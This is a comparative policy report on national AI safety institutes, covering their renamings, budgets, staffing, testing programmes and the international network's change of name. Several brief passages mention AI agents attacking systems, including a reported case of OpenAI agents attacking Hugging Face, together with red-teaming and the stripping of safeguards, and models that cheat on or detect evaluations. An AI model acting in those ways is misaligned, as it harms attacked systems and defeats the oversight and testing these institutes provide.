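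Japan's Cabinet Office divided the world's institutes into three types and proposed to take the best of each. Britain and the United States build up their own testing, the European Union and France rely on law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea draw on open-source software and research communities. Japan would test AI models itself, using benchmarks that government and industry had developed together. More than a year after Britain renamed its institute, the officials described the first type with the English phrase "avoiding surprise", which comes from that institute's original 2023 mission.

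### South Korea's division of tasks

South Korea announced its institute in May 2024 because of a broad set of worries, including both accidents and deliberate misuse. At the time, 유, 노 and colleagues at the country's software policy institute listed inaccurate answers, models whose reasoning nobody can follow, deepfakes, cyber-attacks, and warnings from experts that people might lose control of a superintelligence.

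The National Assembly then gave the institute a legal basis in the AI Basic Act, which passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 allows the science minister to run a safety institute. It defines AI safety as protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI and maintaining the trust that a society with AI needs. The institute's tasks include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods, working on technology and standards, and cooperating with other countries.

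The vote came before both renamings, so the wording does not show that South Korea considered and rejected the British or American change. The definition is also broad enough that the minister could give the institute security work without asking parliament to amend it, since a hacker who uses AI to empty a bank account harms someone's property just as a faulty system might.

The government has so far placed much of that work elsewhere. On 9 February 2026 the internet agency KISA opened its AI security industry division, which, according to ZDNet Korea, handles AI security policy, industry support, new technology and training. KISA also named heads for teams that deal with AI detection and AI vulnerabilities, and set up another division to prevent attacks on software supply chains and government networks.

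The presidential-level National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates the ministries, then became a statutory body under the AI Basic Act. On 25 February 2026 it adopted a three-year AI Action Plan with 99 tasks. ZDNet Korea identified this as the basic plan that Article 6 of the Act requires. One of its main proposals is to let well-meaning hackers search for security flaws, report them to companies and receive rewards.

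A month later the committee turned its security task force into a special committee, led by Lee Won-tae, a professor at Kookmin University. ZDNet Korea reported that the special committee would work with the National Security Office on the safety of AI technology and defence against cyber-attacks. According to the Electronic Times, the strategy committee announced in September that security would become a basic principle at every stage of AI, from development to operation. The special committee was to draw up a Korean framework for AI cybersecurity compatible with foreign ones. Other plans included military AI and a law on defence AI.

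South Korea thus fits the pattern in which a government assigns security to separate bodies. Their remits overlap, because the special committee's task covers the safety of AI technology as well as cybersecurity. If an AI agent attacked a computer system without instructions, both the institute and the committee could claim the case. In Britain, one institute studies such cases both as cyber incidents and as failures of control.

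KISA was responsible for internet security long before anyone proposed an AI safety institute, and AI-assisted hacking was an obvious extension of its job. The government could therefore react strongly to a new cyber threat without changing the safety institute, so the Korean arrangement does not show a decision to protect the institute from security work. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre could have played the same part, but Kyle chose to bring its expertise into the institute's work as well.

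The division could also reduce the institute's influence on safety, even if it keeps every task in Article 12, because ministers may take their most urgent questions to KISA and the special committee. But an institute that does not have to answer for the latest cyber-attack may have more time for slower problems, including bias and people's dependence on chatbots.

South Korea shares the American interest in promoting industry, but here too it acts largely outside the institute. KISA's new division supports companies that sell AI security, and the Action Plan is meant to make the country one of the world's top three in AI. Article 12 does not make national competitiveness the institute's purpose.

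### Safety duties in European law

The European Union has gone furthest in making safety a legal duty, but the duty falls on companies. The AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, spreads widely, and can harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

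Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, record and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity. The European AI Office oversees compliance for the European Commission. It can ask for information and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules.

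These duties indirectly fix the office's safety tasks. The office has to judge whether a developer's tests were good enough, so it needs people who understand how to test for the relevant risks. A commissioner who preferred to emphasise security could rename the AI Safety Unit or change its priorities, but would still have to supervise the evaluations. The Act's preamble lists weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful bias as examples of systemic risks. The European Union's legal duty therefore covers both security and safety, as well as bias, which Britain gave up.

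The law covered security from the start, so none of the three patterns describes this case well. The office also has an economic task. AISI Japan noted in an overview of the Network that the office promotes the use of AI as well as safety. That combination predates the US Center and comes with binding regulation, which the American government opposes.

### Canada and the other members

Canada still treated loss of control as a subject for its institute after Britain renamed its own. On 30 July 2025 the British and Canadian institutes announced the Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on keeping AI systems under control. Japan's Cabinet Office included the project in its review of foreign institutes, which also describes the British move to security. A joint project is weaker evidence than a revised remit, since an institute can finish or join a programme that its government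 no longer cares much about. But the project is some evidence that Canada had not replaced safety with security in the first five months after the British renaming.

Work on standards is weak evidence of American influence, because Singapore's institute could have continued its 2024 work unchanged and still appeared to follow the US Center in 2026. The institute, at Nanyang Technological University, dates from May 2024. According to AISI Japan, its work includes tools for testing the safety of language models, with the aim of contributing to international standards. The American change was in the reason for the standards, which Lutnick tied to the dominance of American technology.

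Australia set up its institute in November 2025, so it had no earlier remit to revise. The joint research it agreed to do with Britain could cover either accidents or attacks. Germany's institute also covered both subjects from the start.

The French and Indian institutes both predate the renamings. Neither has a later official task to compare with its first, so neither country fits any of the three patterns. The same is true of Kenya.

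### Statutes and ministerial decisions

The British and American governments changed their institutes' remits simply by announcing it. A remit set by statute should be harder to change. Japan is a small test of this because ministers control one part of its institute's position and a statute controls another.

Ministers decide the institute's tasks. On the same day in December 2025, the Liberal Democratic Party asked for stronger cyber evaluation and for the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for the institute with the ministries that supervise IPA. The first request needed no legislation, and the task was in the Basic Plan by July 2026. The Cabinet Office noted in April 2026 that the second would require a change in the law. On 1 July the institute's presentation still named METI and the Digital Agency as IPA's supervisors.

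The comparison is imperfect, because a new cyber threat made the first request more urgent, few voters care which ministry supervises an agency, and parliament may pass the change later. Still, it shows how easily the institute's tasks can shift. The government plans to revise the Basic Plan every year for the time being, which would give a future cabinet a regular chance to replace safety with security.

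No one has seriously tried to change the purpose that South Korea's statute gives its institute. The president elected in June 2025 left the institute's safety purpose in place, but he had little reason to undo it because his party had held the majority in the parliament that passed the AI Basic Act. European law has come under more pressure. In November 2025 the Commission announced that it would delay rules on "high-risk" AI by 16 months. Those rules concern uses such as hiring and are separate from the duties on systemic risk, but the delay shows that political pressure can still affect safety rules after they become law.

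Ministers set the remits in Britain, the United States and Japan, and all three changed. The South Korean and European Union remits, which rest on statutes, neither lost nor gained a purpose. If every pair of the five had been equally likely to be the two that stayed the same, the chance of it being the statutory pair would be 1 in 10.

Even that figure overstates the evidence, because it counts Britain and the United States, which are in the comparison only because they changed. A fair test would leave them out. Of the three remaining cases, one changed, and the probability that the change would fall by chance on the only remit without a statute is 1 in 3. The statutes also may not be what preserved the purpose, since a country whose parliament cares enough about safety to legislate might have kept it anyway.

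The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models and the Commission to supervise them. Under the Korean Act, the science minister *may* run an institute, so a minister who lost interest could let it shrink without any change to Article 12.

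## Budgets, staff and testing work

South Korea's safety institute kept its title and its legal task, but in September 2026, 22 months after it opened, only six people there were testing AI models. Japan's institute had about 30 staff, a third of whom also held another post. The UK institute had about 200 staff and nearly 14 times the Korean institute's budget. Money and staff show whether an institute is carrying out the mandate it kept. They also limit what a comparison can detect, because an institute has to do enough testing before anyone can tell whether it has moved from safety towards security.

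### Counting the testers

The business daily 이데일리 made the Korean figure public on 28 September 2026 in *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’*, which reported 200 evaluation staff in Britain, 34 in the United States and 6 in Korea. Lee Jeong-heon, a governing Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee, had obtained the data from the science ministry and the institute.

The three staff figures cover different groups. The journalist 김 (2026) reported in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* that the Korean institute's evaluation office has seven staff, one of whom works on law and norms. The other six run models themselves to test whether a model could help with hacking, whether it gives out dangerous biological information, and whether they can get past its safeguards. The British figure of 200 covers the whole institute. Just over 100 of them are technical staff, which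 makes the ratio of British to Korean staff about 17 to 1 instead of 33 to 1. Some of those 100 research remedies, so the ratio for evaluators alone is probably lower still. It is unclear how many of the 34 American staff test models.

Lee's office also gave a figure of 31 people for Japan's institute. Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) gives the same number and says it includes people who also work for the institute's parent agency, IPA, or for RIKEN, a national research institute. Kenji Hiramoto, the institute's deputy head, told Mynavi News in February 2026 that about 20 people worked there full time and about 10 also held another post.

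Even the British total is uncertain. The Cabinet Office recorded more than 200 staff in September 2025, 90 of them specialists, and a target of 300. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report carried by the Indian Express, gives a figure of roughly 100 employees. That is close to the other counts of technical staff, so it may exclude everyone else.

Lee released his data shortly before the National Assembly's annual audit of ministries, when a striking comparison helps members get attention. The gap is still large after the numbers are corrected.

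| | Budget | Total staff | Technical staff | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About £66m a year | About 200 (September 2026) | 90 specialists (September 2025); over 100 (September 2026) | Priority access to a £1.5bn national resource |
| United States | $10m (fiscal 2026); 23.2bn won in the Korean data | 34, with plans for 80 (September 2026) | Not given separately | Not confirmed |
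| Japan | ¥380m (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget); over 80bn won of related spending (reported September 2026) | 31, including people with other posts; plans for 60 in 2026 and about 200 later | Not given separately | Not confirmed |
| South Korea | 8.9bn won (2026) | Not confirmed | 6 (September 2026) | Five servers with graphics processors, two of them rented |
| Canada, Singapore, Australia | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

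An entry of "not confirmed" does not mean that the institute is small or secretive.

### What the budgets show

Mint's column *AI oversight* gives the British institute's budget as about £66m a year, and Lee's office gives it as 121.6bn won. If both figures are for the same budget, the office used a rate of about 1,840 won to the pound. At that rate, the Korean institute has about £4.8m a year, and related spending in Japan is about £43m.

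Mint also reports that the UK institute received £240m from the government in 2025. At £66m a year that would last more than three and a half years, so it probably covers several years of spending. The Cabinet Office gives the institute's initial budget as £100m. The British government therefore kept funding the institute heavily after dropping "safety" from its name. Some of the money goes to researchers elsewhere, since the AI Security Institute lists more than £15m in grants.

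The US Center's budget was $10m in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In the Korean data, the budget is closer to $17m at the exchange rates implied by the other figures. The Korean office may have counted money from elsewhere in the Commerce Department, but the reason for the difference is unknown.

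The Center had the same budget under either name, so the American record so far does not support dropping the word "safety" as a way to get more money for the same work. The Center's funding prospects have since improved. A bill to give it a basis in law would provide $20m a year, and the bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, said the Center needed closer to $100m. He proposed that amount as an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet know what the Center would need. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, agreed that the Center could use more resources and said it was hard to hire testers who could earn far more at companies.

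Obernolte, the Center's main supporter in the House, argued for a larger budget by citing the "loss of control" at OpenAI, whose agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. The Commerce Department had left that risk out of its announcement a year earlier, in June 2025, so politicians still expected the Center to do its old work despite its new stated purpose.

Japan's spending has risen most steeply, from a very low start. The ¥380m in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget is about £1.9m at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate. In January 2026 METI, the economy ministry, wrote that weak staffing and funding had left the institute's safety and security functions inadequate. The government's fiscal 2026 budget request included a new item, apparently ¥680m according to the Cabinet Office's summary, for the institute and its partners to help people use AI agents securely.

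The 80bn won in Lee's data is harder to interpret, because it refers to "related" spending and may include money for other bodies. In Japan, another Cabinet Office budget table shows ¥24bn for making AI trustworthy. That total also covers safety rules for robots, technology against disinformation, and help for South-East Asian countries with their AI rules, so the share for the institute's expansion could be large or small. Either way, the government increased its spending after its own ministries had complained that the institute was too weak.

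### The 224-to-1 comparison

On 6 October 2026 another Democratic Party member, Lee Ju-hee, compared the Korean science ministry's planned spending on AI performance with its planned spending on safety. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports the figures, which come from the government's 2027 budget proposal. Models, computing and data would get 6.149 trillion won, or 65.2% of the ministry's budget, which is 224 times the 27.4 billion won, or 0.3%, that safety and trust would get.

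The safety figure is for the whole ministry and covers work on deepfakes and ethical impact assessments as well as evaluation and red-teaming, so it gives little indication of the institute's own budget for 2027. The ratio in 2024 was 36 to 1, and in 2023 the ministry classified none of its spending as safety.

The 2027 proposal raises safety spending by 36%, from about 20bn won, and spending on performance and infrastructure by 116%, from about 2.85 trillion won. The ratio for 2026 was therefore about 141 to 1. The 2027 ratio of 224 to 1 is higher because of one project, a 3.85 trillion won purchase of servers with graphics processors, which accounts for most of the 2027 total. Without it, the ratio would be 84 to 1.

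The need for safety testers doesn't grow in proportion to the number of chips a ministry buys, so no particular ratio is correct. But the comparison does show what the ministry could afford. One per cent of the server purchase would be 38.5bn won, more than four times the safety institute's entire budget for 2026. In Japan, the table that lists ¥24bn for trustworthy AI also lists ¥360.5bn for developing AI, 15 times as much. Both headings are broad, and the second includes undersea cables and research on communications networks. But a difference this large is unlikely to come only from how the two governments sort their spending.

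The Korean ministry told the National Assembly that it would announce safety measures in December, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). Both critics belong to the governing party, which makes it harder for ministers to dismiss them as opponents of their AI policy. During the audit, members of parliament asked how many testers and servers the institute had. This is some evidence that the institute does not exist only for show, since organisations of that kind tend to avoid inspection.

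### Five servers

The Korean institute's shortage of computers limits some tests more than others. To test a model that a company offers over the internet, a tester needs little more than an account and money to pay for usage, because the model runs on the company's machines. Testers need their own servers to run open-weight models and to study models whose safeguards they have removed. Removing the safeguards is often the best way to learn what a model can do, because a model that still has them may refuse a dangerous task it is able to perform.

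Lee Jeong-heon's office said that five servers were too few to properly test such models, or models with trillions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A rough calculation supports this. If each server has eight processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, it has 640 gigabytes in total. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for the parameters alone. One copy would need two servers, so the institute could run two copies at a time, with one server left over. The institute's actual processors may have more or less memory. Testing agents makes the shortage worse, because testers have to let an agent work for a long time and repeat the task many times.

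### Testing in South Korea

In the interview with 김 on 19 November 2026, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said he was proudest of its new ability to examine AI before people start to use it. The institute had evaluated the safety of models from Korea's project to build its own foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. It had also taken part in assessments for the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly before either put AI into service.

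Its tests for misuse resemble the British ones, and Kim wants them to go beyond separate security puzzles. He described a test in which a model must find a weakness, get into a system and reach a goal, all in a simulated environment. Unlike a list of correct answers, such a test shows whether a model can combine its skills.

Kim spent much of the interview discussing AI agents. The institute has worked with a research body in Singapore to study how to evaluate their safety. He thinks a person should approve any action that is hard to reverse. Since people cannot watch every step an agent takes, he wants a second AI to monitor its actions, and a log so that people can work out afterwards whether the user's instruction or the agent's judgement was at fault. The British control team studies a similar problem, although Kim spoke mainly about mistakes and excessive permissions, not about models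 that deliberately work against their users.

The institute needs to test models in Korean, which no foreign institute is likely to do for it. A model can be safer in one language than in another, so a good score in English doesn't show how safe it is for Korean users. Kim also wants other countries to accept Korean test results so that companies don't have to repeat the tests. This work serves both safety and industry, so the institute can promote both without changing its purpose.

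The institute also plans a portal where the public can report harm that has already happened. The portal will either supply information or pass the case to the responsible agency. The institute itself checks reports from its volunteers, uses them in its research and shares them with the companies concerned. Neither the British nor the American announcement of 2025 included anything similar. The portal may bring in many complaints about wrong answers and few about serious dangers, and six evaluators could check only a small number of the reports.

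The institute's greatest weakness is its lack of access to models before their release. Without that access, a safety mandate cannot give a country early warning about a new model. Kim said companies do not invite the institute to test their models just because it would like to, and he wants to obtain access through diplomacy and new rules as well as better skills. He did not distinguish between Korean and foreign developers, but the gap is probably largest with foreign ones, because the institute has already assessed models from the Korean project. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States that received it for safety testing, according to The Indian Express.

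Kim cannot make up for this by blocking a release. He said that the institute supplies evidence and that companies and the government decide. He also does not expect it to test everything. Testing whether a model helps someone make a dangerous chemical requires different experts from testing whether it makes teenagers dependent on it, and he wants private firms to take on some of these fields.

In September, Kim told 김 that Britain had the best evaluation technology and that his institute was trying to catch up. So the Korean institute is following Britain in one respect, by trying to learn how the UK institute tests models. It can do that without adopting the UK institute's focus on national security.

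### Japan's guides for companies

The Japanese institute has mostly helped other organisations test their own AI. Its first publication made a point-by-point comparison of Japan's guidelines for AI businesses and the American risk management framework from NIST, so that a company following one could see what the other required. Hiramoto said Europe and Singapore had made similar comparisons. The institute then surveyed which ministries and laboratories were working on which technologies, and used the results to identify where guidance was missing.

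It went on to publish guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming, along with free software. One tool attacks an AI system to test whether it will break the rules of the company that plans to use it, and another helps the company evaluate the system's safety. The Cabinet Office nonetheless judged in April 2026 that the institute had been unable to build tools or run evaluations by itself, most likely with frontier models in mind. A bank can use the red-teaming tool to check whether its customer chatbot gives away private data, but that does not show the government whether a new model could break into the bank's systems.

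Some of the institute's work is about neither safety nor security in the sense that Kyle or Lutnick used. In early 2026 it was consulting on a guide for chief AI officers. About 40% of Japanese companies had created that post, according to a survey Hiramoto cited, but there was no agreed definition of the job. The institute's standards team was working on certification for products that change after they are sold. A car or computer may meet a safety standard when it is bought and fail it after several software updates, so the team wants to combine a test of the product with an audit of how the manufacturer manages updates.

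Hiramoto gave economic reasons for this work. He said that developers want to innovate without worry, buyers want to recognise products they can trust, and common international methods make it easier for Japanese firms to sell abroad. His reasoning resembles the later American framing around standards.

AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), dated 31 March, groups the institute's main activities under evaluation methods and guides, standards and certification, international cooperation, and work with industry and society. There is no separate heading for security. A recent guide covers how companies should respond to incidents that can harm users, such as deepfakes and leaks of information.

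The new money shifts the emphasis to security. The item in the 2026 budget request is for the security of AI agents, and the July plan told the institute to measure how good models are at cyber-attack and defence. The Korean newspaper Asia Today, citing the draft, reported that the government would use the results to press makers of IT products to repair their software quickly. The institute would then provide early warning for the country's cyber defence, a very different role from advising companies on their chatbots.

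Like its Korean counterpart, the Japanese institute needs developers to cooperate. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The Cabinet Office lists three main subjects: sharing information about evaluation, developing tools and benchmarks for capabilities and risks, and exchanging views on the technology's direction. None of these commits Anthropic to giving access to unreleased models, and in July 2026 the government was still seeking access to the newest models. Officials evidently saw evaluation and cyber defence as linked, because the Cabinet Office's slides follow the memorandum with a briefing from Anthropic on AI-assisted attacks, including one in which people did only 10% to 20% of the work.

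On 8 and 9 October 2026, the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 researchers and engineers. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the Korean side presented its red-teaming of multimodal models, which handle material such as images as well as text. On this subject, at least, the Korean institute, which had six evaluators, had expertise to share with the Japanese institute, which planned to grow to 200 people.

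### The work by subject

| Subject | South Korea | Japan | Singapore and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and weapons misuse | Tests for help with hacking and biological weapons; attacks on safeguards | Evaluation of models' cyber skills, ordered in July 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Loss of control and agents | Joint study of agent safety with Singapore; plans for simulated environments and monitoring | Support for the secure use of agents | Singapore: the joint study with Korea. Canada: grants for alignment research with Britain |
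| Reliability in the national language | Evaluation in Korean and in Korean conditions of use | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Harm to users | Volunteers' reports; portal planned for 2027 | Guide to incidents such as deepfakes and leaks | Not confirmed |

South Korea has a safety programme in practice, though a very limited one. It covers all four subjects, including two that would have little place in a body that put national security first: the Korean language and complaints from the public. Japan has moved most clearly towards security, though it started with guidance for companies rather than a programme of safety tests.

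The confirmed research in Singapore and Canada fits a safety purpose better than a security one. Singapore's work on agents covers accidents as well as criminal misuse, and Canada's grants are for alignment. One project from each country is not enough to judge either programme, especially without a budget to compare it with.

Australia's institute is newer than the others, and its supporters are still arguing about how large it should be. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, called for up to A$100m a year, about 0.014% of the federal budget. Its main argument was that Australia could lead a growing industry while managing the risks. If the government accepted that argument, an institute with "safety" in its name would be funded partly on economic grounds.

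These labels are less informative for small institutes. If the six Korean evaluators were split evenly among hacking, biology and safeguards, moving one person from biology to hacking would raise the share of testers on hacking from 33% to 50%. The same transfer in a team of 100 would change the share by one percentage point. A researcher who saw the Korean figures might mistake that one transfer for a sharp turn towards security. The Japanese institute was also too small before 2026 for anyone to infer much about its testing from either label. If it reaches 60 staff, the kinds of specialists it hires will be better evidence of its direction than its name.

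Growth could itself push the Korean institute towards security. Lee Jeong-heon wants parliament to amend the AI Basic Act so that the institute has its own budget and control over hiring, instead of remaining attached to ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. He said this was necessary to build a system of AI *anbo* (national security). The Korean press has used the same word to translate "Security" in the British institute's title. Lee did not ask the institute to drop any of its safety work. But if ministers grant the money because of threats to national security, they will probably expect more tests for those threats, and the portal and the Korean-language tests will have to be funded from what is left.

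## The international network's new name and other joint texts

In December 2025 the Network's ten members removed "safety" from its name. Japan, South Korea and Singapore agreed to this even though their own institutes kept the word. This is the clearest case of other governments accepting a change that Britain and the United States wanted. But the new name doesn't use either government's replacement for "safety", and five months earlier some members had refused to change the name at all.

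### The failed proposal in Vancouver

The institutes' directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, alongside a machine learning conference. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes* described it as their first meeting since the British and American institutes changed their names, which had prompted speculation. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed representatives of every member except Kenya.

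*Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, a report in the Korean trade publication THE AI, gives the fullest account of the dispute. The American side proposed replacing "Safety" in the Network's title with "Standards", and the British side proposed "Security". Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep the old name, so the directors put off the decision until their next meeting. The head of the Korean institute, Kim Myung-joo, also told Yoo that opposition from some members had stopped the proposal. Only THE AI names the objectors, and its report contains slips, such as dating the Paris summit to May instead of February.

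The objectors' reasons do not appear to be public. One plausible reason, which has little to do with fear of AI, is that a network of "AI Security Institutes" or "AI Standards Institutes" would have been named after one government's policy and made the objectors' own institutes look out of date. Only one member had "Security" in its name, or two if the French institute's *sécurité* counts, and only the American one had "Standards".

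Even so, the objection is some evidence of a shared expectation. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann treat protests by other states as a sign that a norm still holds, and three governments protested here. As far as is known, though, they objected only to a new name for the Network, not to the names Britain and the United States had given their own institutes.

The United States had been the Network's first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), but Elizabeth Kelly's departure had left the post empty. The directors also elected Oliver Ilott, the director of the UK institute, to take over in November. The UK, which had just dropped "safety" from its own institute's name, would therefore lead the Network when the question came up again.

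### The new name agreed in San Diego

The US Center hosted the next meeting, in San Diego in early December. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported on 8 December that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, calling it a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became "Network Coordinator", a more modest title than the chair it had expected in July.

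Kim gave a similar explanation in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025), saying the members needed to realign their priorities because AI had changed so quickly in the Network's first year. That may be true, but rapid change is as good a reason to keep "safety" in a title as to remove it. Yoo also reported that Britain had led the calls to drop the old name. In the same interview, Kim said his institute was preparing a "national AI safety ecosystem master plan", so he was still using "safety" for new work at home even though he had given it up in the Network's title.

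Under the compromise, Britain and the United States got rid of "safety", and the objectors avoided "security" and "standards". The new name refers instead to the testing of models, which every institute had done from the start. It fits whether a government measures a model's hacking skills because it fears an attack or because it wants to know if its own companies are ahead.

The new wording is closer to the American approach, since NIST, the US Center's parent body, has traditionally specialised in precise measurement. When NIST renamed its AI consortium in May 2026, it assigned the group to work on "AI measurement, innovation, and adoption", according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. But "measurement" also suits the UK institute, whose work had always centred on testing, so the word does not prove that Washington chose the name.

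Members could agree to the Network's new name without changing their own. The UK institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026) describes papers by the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, so both had kept their names seven months after the Network changed its own. With Japan and South Korea, four institutes could have dropped "safety" and did not, which lowers the 95% upper limit on the chance of such a renaming from 78% to about 53% (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). The true limit is probably higher, because this calculation treats the four decisions as independent and three of the four institutes had objected together in Vancouver.

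### From a mission about risk to a shared method

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) used the word "safety" 15 times, not counting the heading, and "risks" seven times. In the British announcement of December 2025, "safety" occurs twice, both times in the Network's old name, and "risk" does not occur.

| | Mission statement, November 2024 | British announcement, December 2025 | Best-practice document, July 2026 |
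|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Advance AI safety, understand risks and minimise harm | Keep the science of measurement up to date; build trust so that people adopt AI | Help outside evaluators test models, in support of trusted adoption |
| Place of risk | The main reason for the Network | Not mentioned | One possible reason for a test, alongside comparing models |
| Work | Research, joint tests, shared guidance, inclusion of countries at every level of development | Exchange of knowledge and best practices | Choosing, running and checking automated tests |

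The December announcement makes a version of Kelly's argument that safety leads to trust and trust to adoption, but it replaces safety with measurement. In this version, measurement leads to public trust, trust to adoption, and adoption to innovation and jobs. The new argument is weaker, because accurately measuring a dangerous model gives nobody a reason to trust it unless somebody acts on the result.

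The mission statement by ten governments is better compared with the members' joint text of February 2026 than with one government's press release. The joint text, which appeared in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, lists eight points on which the members agreed. Among other things, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, check the results for faults, report their uncertainty, and consider how models perform in different languages and cultures. The word "safety" again occurs only in the Network's former name.

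That text also left open whether evaluators should use "risk models", which are theories of how what a test measures could lead to real-world harm, for instance how skill at finding software flaws could lead to a power cut. Some participants pointed out that not every evaluation measures risk, which is reasonable, since a mathematics test may have no such theory behind it. In 2024 the members had described understanding risks as part of their institutes' purpose, but by 2026 they were leaving room for tests unrelated to danger.

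Each government could present the eight points as serving its own purpose. The British introduction to them was about trust and confident adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that the United States was taking part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the US Center would keep advocating American interests in the Network's discussions. The eight points are consistent with both accounts, and a Korean official could justify them as AI safety work.

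### The best-practice document

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models they did not develop. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers.

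Much of the guidance is about elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as the purpose of the test requires. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill or because the instructions were poor, and an evaluator who mistakes poor instructions for a lack of skill may declare a dangerous model harmless. So evaluators try different instructions and settings. If they then report the score on the questions they used for this tuning, they may overestimate the model's ability, because they chose settings that happen to suit those questions.

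The members therefore recommend splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% kept unseen for the final score. Splitting the questions makes the final score less precise. With 200 questions, the score might be based on only 50, and if the model answers half of those correctly, the usual margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 7 for all 200. The members treat the percentages as a rule of thumb and say that the number of questions in each set matters more.

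All of this applies whether an institute works on safety, security or national competition. The US Center needs good elicitation to compare a Chinese model with an American one fairly, and the UK institute needs it to find out whether a model could help a criminal. The members also drew on each other's work. NIST AI 800-2, the American guidance on automated tests, had more influence than any other single text, but as a testing manual and not as a statement of purpose. The members also recommended British and Singaporean testing software and cited the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

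The document's scope is better evidence of the retreat from safety than its vocabulary is. In early 2024 the British institute described four kinds of test: automated questions, red-teaming, human uplift studies and tests of agents. The document covers only the first. It also leaves out tests of propensity, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, although a government worried about loss of control would want that information. It does include two warnings relevant to that worry, that evaluators should look for models that cheat and for models that change their behaviour when they notice a test.

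The scope may be narrow simply because the members expected new evaluators to start with automated tests. They said that later publications might cover other kinds. After the Seoul meeting, the UK institute wrote that the next guidance would focus particularly on agents. If it covers agents that act against their users' wishes, the Network will have returned to a central safety problem under a title that does not mention safety.

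Three members also published papers on questions left open in February. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) starts from the fact that people mostly use applications built on models, such as a bank's chatbot, and rarely the model itself. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to work out first which decision their results would inform, and to begin with light tests. Canada's paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, argues for openness about methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. It also lists a contribution from the Safety Unit of the European AI Office. In the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), Australia credited its part in the main document to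 its own AI Safety Institute.

### Joint tests before and after the change

The 2024 mission statement also provided for joint tests, and the Network has published three. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces each member's part in them. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, covered agents, and the United States did not take part.

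In the third exercise, Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. For the Singaporean part, the researchers tested two models as agents in nine languages and used two others to judge how safely the agents behaved. People who could see the judges' verdicts then assessed the agents' behaviour themselves. The tests were mainly meant to find problems in the testing method, so the models' scores mattered less. Adan and colleagues report that the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on them could therefore wrongly conclude that an agent was safe for Kiswahili speakers.

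The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in any of the three. They found none for Canada either, so national wealth does not fully explain which countries ran models. The published reports do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to leave that work to others. If Zimmermann and colleagues are right that states turn against a norm when its institutions treat them unfairly, who runs the tests may matter more to the Network's future than its name.

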